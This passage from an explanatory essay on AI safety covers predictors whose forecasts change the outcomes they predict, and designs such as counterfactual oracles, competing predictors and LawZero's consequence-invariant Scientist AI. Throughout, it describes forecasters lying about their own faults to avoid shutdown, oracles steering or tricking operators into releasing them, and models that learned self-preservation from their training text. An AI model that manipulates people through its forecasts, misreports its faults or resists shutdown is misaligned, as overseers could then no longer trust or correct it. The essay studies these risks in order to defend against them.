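and going downhill leads to 0.5. A method that also counts the effect of the forecast on the outcome uses the slope of the total loss, which is $-1.2(p-0.5)$. Going downhill then leads away from 0.5, to 0 or 1. The two methods use the same loss and the same concerts, but they push in opposite directions.

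Oesterheld and colleagues expect ordinary training on observed outcomes to lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. They warn that other common methods lead back to optimal forecasts. One is reinforcement learning that tries out forecasts and reinforces those that score well. Another is an outer search that compares whole learning algorithms by their accumulated scores. Researchers have tested the effect of this kind of search in small systems.

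A trained predictor may not manipulate anyone, even if its score would reward manipulation. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats a trained system as if it maximised the reward it had in training, while acknowledging that this goal is "a kind of fiction" once training is over. On this approach, a system trained on data it couldn't influence keeps answering as if its answers had no effect, even when people act on them.

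Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is less confident. Hudson describes three ways that the incentive could get into a system, but doesn't claim that they are common. A predictor might learn to search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data alone, then generalise differently once it knows that people will act on its answers. Or companies might keep whichever predictors have the best records.

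### When several forecasts would come true

Many questions have more than one fixed point. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance $p$ of a run on a bank, and the actual chance becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be correct. Their expected quadratic losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Among correct forecasts, proper scores reward the extreme ones, and here calm and panic tie for first place. A system that is free to give incorrect forecasts does best of all by announcing that a run is certain. This makes the chance of a run 0.946 and reduces the loss to 0.054.

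A system that settles on a fixed point may cause a panic, though it doesn't choose one for the sake of its score. If it keeps adjusting its forecast to what happens, it ends up at 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6, and at 0.9 from any above. The bank's future may then depend on an arbitrary starting value in the training code, which endangers the bank but doesn't give the system a goal.

Such a forecast can also be correct without being useful. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find forecasts that influence events and still match them. But some of these forecasts explain none of the variation between cases. For example, a school might predict that every pupil has a 50% chance of passing, and teachers might respond in a way that makes this true.

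Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that people want forecasts to influence them, so the danger comes from the system's choice between correct forecasts. For example, a founder might ask how likely her start-up is to succeed when forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if the system gave it. By choosing one, the system sets her chance of success. A capable system could learn to use this influence.

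Heitzig therefore proposes that the system report a set of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so the system has no choice about what to report. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react, this set is a range. One end is the probability of the event if nobody gets a forecast, and the other is the fixed point that repeated adjustment would reach from there. If concerts sell out 20% of the time without a forecast, the range for the concert would be 0.2 to 0.5.

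A range like that is less useful than a number and may leave out some fixed points, although Heitzig also describes a version that includes them all. The range is also hard to reward with a proper score, so developers would need another way to check that the system follows the rule.

### Adding up scores over time

Suppose a forecaster tries to get the highest total score over ten questions, with an expected loss of 0.1 on each. If its developers award 1 minus the loss, it expects to score 0.9 per question, so if operators stop it after the first question, its expected total falls by $9\times0.9=8.1$. If the developers award minus the loss, it expects to score −0.1 per question, and stopping it after the first raises its expected total by 0.9. As with the logarithmic score earlier, a constant that doesn't affect the incentive to forecast honestly determines whether the forecaster does better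 by avoiding shutdown or by seeking it.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Death here means that the agent makes no more observations, which is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. If the agent's rewards are never negative and some option is worth more than zero, it avoids any action that leads to certain death. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Adding a constant to every reward changes the value of staying alive, but the value of death remains zero.

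They tentatively suggested using this to build agents that would destroy themselves once capable enough, but acknowledged that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

The incentive also affects honesty when a forecast can influence whether operators shut the system down. Suppose operators ask the forecaster how likely it is to have a serious fault, and will switch it off if the answer is above 0.5. The true chance is 0.9. Answering 0.5 instead raises its expected loss by $0.4^2=0.16$ but keeps it running. If each later round is worth 0.9, a single extra round more than makes up for the loss from lying. If each later round instead adds 0.1 to its loss, a forecaster with only a 10% chance of a fault has the opposite incentive. Answering slightly more than 0.5 raises its expected loss by about 0.16 but avoids nine rounds that would have added 0.9 in total.

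Developers could try to balance these incentives by awarding 0.1 minus the loss, so that each round scores zero on average. This is utility indifference again, and it has the same weakness as a fixed bonus for shutdown. If the questions become harder and the expected loss rises to 0.2, each round lowers the total score by 0.1 on average, and the forecaster does better if somebody stops it. Using the average score instead of the total makes the constant irrelevant, but a forecaster that expects easier questions later would still gain by staying on.

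Scoring each answer alone, with no credit or blame for later ones, removes both incentives. The honest answer about the fault then scores best again, whatever constant the developers add to the score.

But it doesn't remove the reward for influence within a question. Suppose someone asks whether the operators will switch the system off this year, and their decision depends on the forecast as in the concert example. Answers of 0 and 1 both score better than the honest answer of 0.5. The scoring then rewards the system for making its fate predictable, whether or not it survives.

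### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose breaking the link between a forecast's influence and its score. Their counterfactual oracle gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. After each answer, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the operators switch the oracle off, give it a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which people never see the answer and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. The reward is

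$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $o$ is the answer, $F$ is the quantity in question, $S$ is a proper score, and $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle does best by reporting what it would expect if nobody read its answer. It would gain nothing from an answer that tricked people into releasing it, because people see answers only when the reward is already fixed at zero. This works even if the oracle is far more intelligent than its operators and wants as much reward as possible. But the oracle must not be able to influence the random draw. If the score $S$ is never positive, as with a negative squared error, the oracle would rather avoid erasures, and if a large enough constant is added to $S$, it would rather cause them.

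Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies' profits were fixed at 25, 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company's profit was 70% of the fixed amount plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. Over training, the network's error fell to zero for the forecasts that nobody read, but not for those that people read.

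That remaining error is part of the design. For the company that would have made 6, the public forecast that would come true is 10.5, but the oracle is not rewarded for finding it. Heitzig objects that the oracle therefore describes the wrong world, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and its users have read it.

How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. An investor wants to know the actual profit, but city officials who ask how many people a flood will kill want to know how many would die if nobody acted, so that they can act. Holtman makes this point about warnings in general, which people hope will be self-negating prophecies.

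The method also has practical costs:

- The oracle learns only from erasures. If one answer in a hundred is erased, developers need a hundred questions for each training example.
- During an erasure, somebody still has to find out the true answer. An oracle's opinion about a medical treatment is worth little unless doctors test the treatment in the cases where nobody reads that opinion.
- People mustn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world influenced by the second one's answer.

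Holtman describes a version in which erasures happen only in the system's internal model, so no answers are wasted. The system must then predict how people would respond to a blank screen, though it has never seen them face one. It might learn this from times when they received answers to unrelated questions. In another approach, from Bengio and colleagues, LawZero's predictor treats its own published answers as outside interventions, so only the scaffold has to choose between fixed points.

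Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, gets a score for answers that people do read, but may pick only from a short list that its designers consider safe. They stress that it must be designed to maximize only the score for its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are safe individually but together lead people to release it. A short list limits the harm an answer can do, but doesn't stop the oracle from choosing an answer that comes true because people read it. If it has to name the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy the share it names and push up the price.

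### Forecasts for each possible decision

Influence can also make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above a half, and a wave occurs if and only if they don't. A forecast above a half then prevents the wave and any other forecast allows it, so every forecast is wrong.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) recommend a separate forecast for each possible decision. The forecast "a wave without distancing, no wave with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through their decision.

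However, the forecaster can then gain by influencing the decision. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work, put here in terms of a hospital. Treatment A works half of the time and treatment B a quarter of the time, and the hospital uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both rates correctly, the hospital uses A and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If it forecasts that A works only 20% of the time, the hospital uses B and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The false forecast isn't discovered because the hospital never tries A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't guarantee correct forecasts in general, even when there is a separate forecast for each decision.

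One solution is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the hospital. This aligns its incentives with the hospital's but also makes the training objective rank states of the world, which advocates of goal-free predictors want to avoid.

Their other solution is to penalize the forecaster only for its error and not for how unpredictable the event is. In the concert example, the loss is then $0.04(p-0.5)^2$, and the honest forecast is best. This also mostly removes the forecaster's incentive to influence its own survival, since a correct forecast has zero loss in every round. A forecaster that makes mistakes would still add a little to its loss by continuing.

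The error is hard to measure because developers have to estimate the actual chance from results. For yes-or-no questions, Boeken and colleagues' estimate requires at least two results for each decision that occurs. Developers can get these for daily traffic but not for the failure of a particular bank. Boeken and colleagues have tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

### Predictors that compete

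Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors compete. Each one's score is its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always sum to zero. A predictor that steers the hospital towards a more predictable treatment also makes the question easier for the others, so its own score does not improve.

Suppose two predictors both falsely say that treatment A works 20% of the time. The hospital uses B and the predictors tie. But if the hospital believes the more optimistic forecast for each treatment, either predictor can win by telling the truth. The hospital then uses A, and the honest predictor has an expected loss of 0.25 while its rival has 0.34, so the shared lie isn't stable. Hudson proves that, under this decision rule, predictors in equilibrium are honest about the best option and the decision-maker chooses it. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring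 rule can achieve this without favouring some outcomes over others, which suggests that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

Competition can also remove a predictor's incentive to survive. In equilibrium, every predictor expects a score of zero, so it expects to gain nothing from later rounds. This holds only if the developers add no constant to the scores and the predictors are equally good. A predictor that regularly beats its rivals would gain from every extra round.

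The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, while real systems may have different information. The scoring also gives predictors little reason to be accurate about options that nobody takes, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. The options must also be specific enough, because if someone asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not about each dish, a predictor can still influence what they order.

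Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. The training deliberately took into account how each forecast affected the decision. Without competition, the networks became better at predicting the results of the actions the decision-maker took. But after an initial improvement, their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and the decision-maker did better.

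In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Competition between two differing predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it alone. This is encouraging for developers who know a predictor has learned to steer people. But since Hudson built the incentive into the training, the experiments don't show how often a predictor would learn to do this when nobody intended it.

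## Training a predictor that gains nothing from outcomes

Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is scored only on forecasts that nobody has read. Hudson scores published forecasts but relies on competition between predictors to keep the forecasts honest. LawZero plans to train the Scientist AI without scoring its published forecasts. Bengio and colleagues call the intended result a "disinterested" predictor, meaning one with no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about.

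### Four restrictions on training

Each training run uses a fixed dataset. If developers close the dataset in January and the predictor forecasts a bank failure in March, nothing that happens to the bank can affect that run.

The predictor still has to learn to answer questions about the future, and the dataset contains no answers to those. Bengio and colleagues assume that causes work the same way in the future as in the past, so that data on old bank failures bear on new ones. Their training also penalises the predictor for contradicting itself. One check, which *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies to existing language models, is the law of total probability. With only two cases, $B$ and not $B$, it requires

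$$P(A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)+P(\text{not }B)\,P(A\mid\text{not }B).$$

Suppose a predictor gives a 30% chance of a dry summer, an 80% chance that the harvest fails if the summer is dry, and a 10% chance that it fails otherwise. These answers imply a $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.1=31\%$ chance of a failed harvest. If the predictor gives 50% when asked directly, training can reduce the gap without using the outcome of the harvest.

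The second restriction concerns the objective $J$, which must be zero for the posterior $P_n$ and greater than zero for every other predictor. A predictor cannot reduce $J$ by influencing the fans, as it could with the quadratic loss in the concert example, because the prior and the fixed data determine $P_n$ regardless of what anyone publishes later. But nobody can calculate $P_n$ exactly for most interesting questions, so developers need an objective that they can calculate and that still has its only minimum at $P_n$. The 2026 paper states this requirement but doesn't give a formula that meets it.

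Under LawZero's rule, developers also may not select a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether real, predicted or desired. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice between checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Suppose developers save five checkpoints, let the public use each for a month, and keep the one with the best forecasting record. A checkpoint whose forecasts came true because people read them might well win. Developers have to compare the checkpoints on the original data instead.

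The rule covers good effects as well as bad ones. Developers can't favour a predictor for giving answers that prevented a bank run, since that would also train it to choose answers for their effects. LawZero leaves it to the guardrail to prevent harm.

Finally, the predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't follow a plan that depends on remembering its earlier answers. This protection is limited, because a predictor could still steer events if each query described the current situation, just as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by reacting to the current temperature. The scaffold may also include earlier queries in a new one.

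Commenters on the forum post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* disagreed about how much training on past data can achieve. (A consequentialist here is a system that chooses its outputs for their results.) One argued that the post's examples assume an agent already trapped in a box, whereas people normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations. Another replied, paraphrasing the post, that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. LawZero's restrictions remove a reward for influence but don't rule out this possibility, so LawZero also argues that dangerous predictors are rare and that training is unlikely to select them.

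### Published forecasts as interventions

If a well-informed forecaster announces a 90% chance that a concert will sell out, the announcement is evidence that the band was already popular. If someone picks 90% at random and announces it, the number is no evidence about the band, but fans who believe it will still hurry to buy tickets. Statisticians call the second case an intervention and write it with the symbol "do".

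LawZero wants the predictor to treat its own published answers as interventions. Supposing that an answer is published can then change the predictor's estimates about the future, but not about the past. If $\widetilde Q$ is the answer that the scaffold publishes, the predictor's task is to estimate

$$Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde Q(y\mid x)=q)\big),$$

the probability of $y$ if the scaffold publishes $q$. For the concert, the correct estimate is $0.1+0.8q$. There is one correct estimate for each $q$, so the predictor never has to choose between fixed points.

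The scaffold has to choose when there is more than one fixed point. The concert has only one, at 0.5, but the bank in the earlier example has three, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to use explicit criteria that people have audited, and they allow it to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which is 0.1 for the bank. A few months earlier, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a choice that ignores consequences, such as the answer that "commits the least about the future". For the bank, that would presumably be 0.6, which would make a run six times as likely as an answer of 0.1 would.

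Choosing 0.1 is better for the depositors, but a scaffold that chooses it prefers one state of the world to another, so the deployed system has a goal even if the predictor inside it has none. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post on the same problem, objects that an oracle choosing the better forecast for humanity raises the same alignment question as an agent acting directly on the world. The post proposes a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its own prediction when choosing it and therefore has only one valid answer. LawZero's design keeps those effects in the prediction, so someone still has to answer the alignment question, but they do so in code that other people can read.

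If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the answer closest to being a fixed point, though this may not help much. In the Covid-19 example, a forecast above 0.5 prevents the wave and any other forecast allows it. The closest answer is 0.5. The wave then happens for certain, so the forecast is off by 0.5.

All of this depends on the predictor correctly estimating the effects of its answers, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on statements about interventions in small causal models. Developers could also set up toy situations where a published forecast changes the outcome, and add the results to the data. When training simulates the effects of a published answer, developers must prevent corrections from passing back through that answer to the network. Otherwise, the network would be trained to change its answers in order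 to change the results.

### Shuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues would ban developers from selecting for consequences. They also use rearrangements of possible futures to define a mathematical property that a predictor, an objective or a training process either has or lacks.

A shuffle $\sigma$ maps each possible history of the world to one with exactly the same past, without changing the prior probability of any event. For example, if the only thing left to chance is a fair coin, and Alice wins a bet on heads while Bob wins on tails, one shuffle swaps the two histories. This turns the question "Will Alice win?" into "Will Bob win?". If Alice instead needed to roll a six on a fair die, no shuffle could swap winning with losing, because they aren't equally likely, but one could still swap sixes with twos.

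A predictor is consequence-invariant if every question gets the same answer as its shuffled version:

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)\quad\text{for every shuffle }\sigma.$$

In the coin example, an invariant predictor has to give Alice and Bob the same chance. The predictor has to be invariant under many shuffles, because the paper represents all future chance events as strings of fair coin flips, and reversing the result of any of these flips is a shuffle.

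Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers the shuffled version. An objective $J$ is invariant if $J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$. An objective with a bonus for making Alice win isn't invariant, because it scores a predictor that helps Alice higher than its shuffled counterpart that helps Bob. A training process is invariant if, for any predictors $A$ and $B$, a training step is as likely to turn $\sigma A$ into $\sigma B$ as it is to turn $A$ into $B$.

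Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the process to be invariant, but not every partly trained predictor. A network that starts from random weights makes lopsided errors, so it will almost certainly not be invariant at first.

They prove that the posterior has the property:

$$P_n(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y\wedge\sigma x\wedge D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x\wedge D_n)}=\frac{P_0(\sigma y\wedge\sigma x\wedge\sigma D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x\wedge\sigma D_n)}=\frac{P_0(y\wedge x\wedge D_n)}{P_0(x\wedge D_n)}=P_n(y\mid x).$$

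The first step is the definition of conditional probability. The second replaces $D_n$ with $\sigma D_n$, which is equal to it because the data are in the past and shuffles don't change the past. The third holds because shuffles don't change prior probabilities. The proof applies to the ideal target, not to any network that approximates it. Invariance also doesn't imply accuracy, since a predictor that always answers 0.5 is invariant.

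Bengio and colleagues argue that any objective that rewards a predictor for bringing about one of two equally likely futures must violate the property. A reward for making the world predictable is harder to detect. In the concert example, published forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well, and both beat the honest forecast of 0.5. If we swap selling out with not selling out, and each forecast with its opposite, the scores don't change, so this shuffle doesn't expose the problem, though others might. The plain ban on selecting for effects excludes such a reward, but the paper leaves exactly how the ban relates to the formal property to future work.

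### A random walk that follows its forecasts

The paper's main example is a walker on a line of whole numbers who steps left or right at random. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the predictor publishes, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, so the predictor could steer the walker without making a mistake.

Suppose the walker is at 0 when developers deploy the predictor. To steer the walker to 10, the predictor can publish 3/4 whenever the walker is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. The walker then moves right by an average of half a unit per step, so it takes about 20 steps to reach 10. Nobody could detect this steering by checking the forecasts' accuracy.

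The useful shuffle here is a mirror. It flips all the coins that decide the steps, and replaces each published probability with 1 minus itself. Every history then becomes one in which the walker goes the opposite way. Let $b(z)$ be the predictor's bias at position $z$, meaning its forecast of a right step minus 1/2. An invariant predictor must satisfy

$$b(-z)=-b(z),$$

so its bias at −3 must be the opposite of its bias at 3, and it can have no bias at 0.

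| Rule | Bias at −3 | Bias at 3 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards 10 | +1/4 | +1/4 | No |
| Steer towards 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 | Yes |
| Steer towards 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | −1/4 | +1/4 | Yes |

The first rule fails because it treats right and left differently. Bengio and colleagues point out that the mirror doesn't rule out steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The third rule is also invariant, provided it has no bias at 0. So an invariant predictor can still strongly influence the walker, as long as it doesn't favour one side.

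In a second example, the positions form a ring, like the hours on a clock. The walker starts at a random position after deployment. Shuffles can then rotate the ring, so no position is special and an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them.

On the line, 0 is special because the walker was there at deployment. The mirror therefore doesn't rule out a predictor that pulls things back to how they were at deployment. This exception is awkward for the shutdown problem because a newly deployed system is switched on, so returning things to that state could include undoing a shutdown.

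### Permuting futures and permuting rewards

The power-seeking theorems also permute outcomes, by swapping an agent's rewards between end states and counting how many of the resulting agents avoid shutdown. This count depends on the swaps producing agents that behave differently. Shuffling equally likely futures leaves the posterior unchanged, so it doesn't produce predictors that behave differently, and there is no majority that keeps its options open.

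However, the theorems allow many more swaps than a shuffle does. They let us swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any other end state, however likely each is, while a shuffle has to preserve the past and every prior probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that operators will switch a system off this year. No shuffle can swap "switched off" with "still running", because their probabilities differ. A shuffle could swap the coin flips that lead to shutdown with an equally likely set that doesn't, but that second set might have no description short enough to fit in a question.

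Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection gets stronger as people can express more of these swaps in queries, and call this a "critical caveat" that they do not analyse. So consequence invariance rules out one source of bias, a training signal that favours one of two interchangeable futures, but doesn't by itself show that a predictor is neutral about its own shutdown.

### Limits of the property

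Invariance is hard to test from outside. To show that a predictor violates it, a tester has to find a shuffle that moves the relevant events, then compare the predictor's answers with and without the shuffle. This is easy for the random walk, but the mirror image of an election or a change of government is hard to define.

The predictor's neutrality also depends on its prior. In the random walk, Bengio and colleagues assume that all published forecasts are equally likely beforehand, which lets the mirror swap them. Suppose the prior instead assigns probability 1 to the published forecasts pushing the walker to 10. The honest prediction is then that the walker will go right, and publishing that prediction makes it true. The posterior is still invariant, because the proof holds for any prior, but the walker ends up at 10.

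The property also does not restrict answers about events that the past has already settled. If somebody has set a timer that is certain to switch a system off at midnight, no shuffle changes the shutdown. Published predictions count as part of the future, so the property still covers their influence on any event that is not yet settled.

The requirement on the training process may be the hardest to meet. According to Bengio and colleagues, it holds automatically if the objective is an average over training questions and gives each question the same weight as its shuffled version. It is less clear that the training updates meet the requirement, because correcting one answer in a neural network also changes other answers that depend on the same parameters. Correcting an answer about Alice may change other answers about Alice more than the corresponding answers about Bob. Bengio and colleagues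 concede that the requirement is strong and may need relaxing.

A partial remedy is to separate beliefs about how the world works from forecasts:

$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D_n)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big).$$

The first term fits explanations to the data. The second makes forecasts agree with those explanations, and "sg" (stop-gradient) prevents it from changing the explanations. In the harvest example, the second term would move the forecast from 0.5 towards 0.31, but couldn't change the predictor's theory of droughts to fit the forecast. Bengio and colleagues say this is enough to satisfy the plain ban, but they have not yet analysed whether it satisfies the formal requirement.

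### Retraining on a changed world

A predictor trained only on data up to January would soon be out of date. LawZero therefore allows later training runs to use a larger dataset that includes what happened after people used an earlier version. Each run still treats its own data as fixed, and an earlier version is not rewarded for making a later version's data easier to predict.

The new data can even reduce the problem of influence. If the records show what the earlier version published, the next version can learn how fans respond to each forecast and predict the response directly.

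But the earlier version's influence is now part of the past, which shuffling can't change. If the first version steers the walker to 10, the second version starts with the walker at 10. Invariance no longer rules out a predictor that keeps the walker there.

Selection between versions is a more serious risk. Suppose half of the trained versions happen to publish a 55% chance of a right step at every position, and the other half publish 45%. Developers run each version for 100 steps and keep those whose walkers finish to the right of where they started. About 82% of the right-leaning versions pass, but only 13% of the left-leaning ones, so about 86% of the versions the developers keep lean to the right, even though no update in any training run rewarded that lean.

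The 2026 paper forbids letting deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors. This rule applies to developers, but customers and investors also choose among predictors. If they compare forecasting records, they will prefer a predictor that announces sell-outs as certain to an honest one. A developer that follows the rule strictly also gives up some of the best evidence about whether its product works.

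Selection can even produce something like shutdown avoidance. Suppose ten companies each ask their predictor how likely it is to have a serious fault, and withdraw it if the answer is above 0.5. The right answer is 0.5 in every case, but by accident five predictors output 0.4 and five output 0.6. The five still in use all understate their chance of having a serious fault, although none of them has a preference for staying in use.

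How far selection could shape a predictor depends on what passes from one version to the next. Choosing one version out of eight supplies at most three bits, enough to pick out a simple tendency but far too few to build a complicated strategy in one round. If developers start each version from new random weights, the previous version's accidental tendencies disappear unless the code, the prior or the data produced them. If developers continue from the old weights to save money, those tendencies can survive and accumulate. LawZero plans to start the Scientist AI from random weights, but Bengio and colleagues do not analyse selection over many generations.

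Developers could compare versions only on data from before deployment, as LawZero requires for checkpoints. They could also use Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures and compare versions on forecasts that nobody has read. The unread forecasts would provide fresh evidence of accuracy without rewarding influence, but customers could still choose a predictor based on its public record.

### What LawZero has built and tested

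As of late 2026, LawZero has published a design and an argument for it, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the program that would separate facts from claims in the training data, but not a finished algorithm. It also doesn't test whether current training methods can produce a predictor as capable as a language model. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement released with the paper, LawZero calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team proposes experiments to test them.

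The experiments listed on LawZero's *Research* page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers either switched off some of a model's internal activations or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off activations this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could tell from such disturbances that it is being trained. If it could, its good behaviour in training would be weaker evidence of how it would behave once deployed. The experiments don't test LawZero's own training method.

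*Latent Coherence* doesn't test it either, because the models it examines never had this training. Bengio and colleagues suggest an intermediate experiment in which developers train an existing language model further with the new objective and data. This could show whether the method improves safety and accuracy. But the model might keep human drives it had already learned to imitate, so it would not be the system the safety argument describes.

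LawZero now has the resources to attempt more. In July it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

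A guardrail that blocks harmful actions would show that the predictor's estimates of harm are useful. It would not rule out steering, because the random walk shows that a predictor can steer outcomes even when its forecasts are perfect. Researchers could test for steering in the same toy world by training a small network to forecast the walker's steps and checking whether its forecasts at 3 and −3 add up to 1.

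## How goals can enter a predictor, and how much is enough to matter

LawZero's training rules stop developers from rewarding a predictor for influencing events, but a network can acquire a goal without any such reward. It can copy one from the people whose writing it learns to predict, or training can produce one by accident. Even an ideal Bayesian predictor might give weight to a theory of the world that includes a schemer. How much this matters depends on how strong the goal is and on what the predictor could achieve by acting on it.

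### Imitating people who have goals

Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that language models reproduce the goals of the people whose text they imitate. Characters in stories usually try to prevent their own death or dismissal, and a model has to predict this behavior to continue such stories well. If someone presents the model itself as the character about to be replaced, the most likely continuation may be one in which it resists.

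*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested how far this depends on the text about AI in a model's training data. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in that text. One learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well when the stakes were high.

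The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown, was always one that would help with many different goals. At this stage the models had learned only to predict text. The table shows how often they chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
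|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the content of the questions would score about 50%, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The 45% for ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that training on such text makes a model prefer to stay switched on. The score changed little with the documents about bad behaviour but a great deal with those about good behaviour, so a small share of the training text can strongly change which actions a purely predictive model picks.

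A model that picks the bad action may just be correctly predicting what an AI character would do in a story, without having any preferences of its own. The difference stops mattering once someone runs the model as an assistant and carries out whatever it writes.

Some of the effect remained after Tice and colleagues trained all four models further as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI now chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

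Other experiments suggest that motives learned from documents are fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the examples showed a dispatcher putting profit first, although the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before when asked about it in conversation.

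Developers of a predictor can learn from this that a little bad data late in training can undo a lot of careful preparation, and that a model's stated values are a poor test of what it will do.

Self-preservation learned from direct examples also carries over to new situations. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on single exchanges in which a model treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In a later test, a user repeatedly asked one of these models for a short incident note, and the model recommended keeping itself available through a planned migration. It did so openly, without refusing or deceiving.

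LawZero's remedy is to record most text as communication acts, so that the predictor is trained to explain why somebody wrote "I don't want to die" instead of learning to write it. This should change the network's default behavior, but the network could still imitate people. Bengio and colleagues point out that one could recover a language model's next-word probabilities from their predictor by asking how likely a text is to continue with each word. A scaffold that queried the predictor for what a frightened person would write next, and published the answer, would reintroduce the human drives.

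### Feedback from people and from deployment

Training a model on people's ratings rewards it for giving answers that people like. Bengio blames this for flattery, since telling people what they want to hear often scores better than telling them the truth. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that language models with more training on human feedback also expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 paper cautions that a model's choice to keep running in such a test doesn't demonstrate a motive.

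Feedback can also come from the effects of the predictions themselves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the classic experiments, in which a very simple predictor had to forecast two random numbers. Each number had an average of zero, so the best forecast for each, taken alone, was zero. But if the predictor forecast more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly zero on the next step and so easier to predict.

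Predictors trained with ordinary gradient descent did not use the loophole, because each update depended only on the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many predictors side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Predictors that happened to forecast above 0.5 had an easier task later, so they scored better and were copied more often. In large populations, the predictors often came to use the loophole, although the updates to each one never rewarded it.

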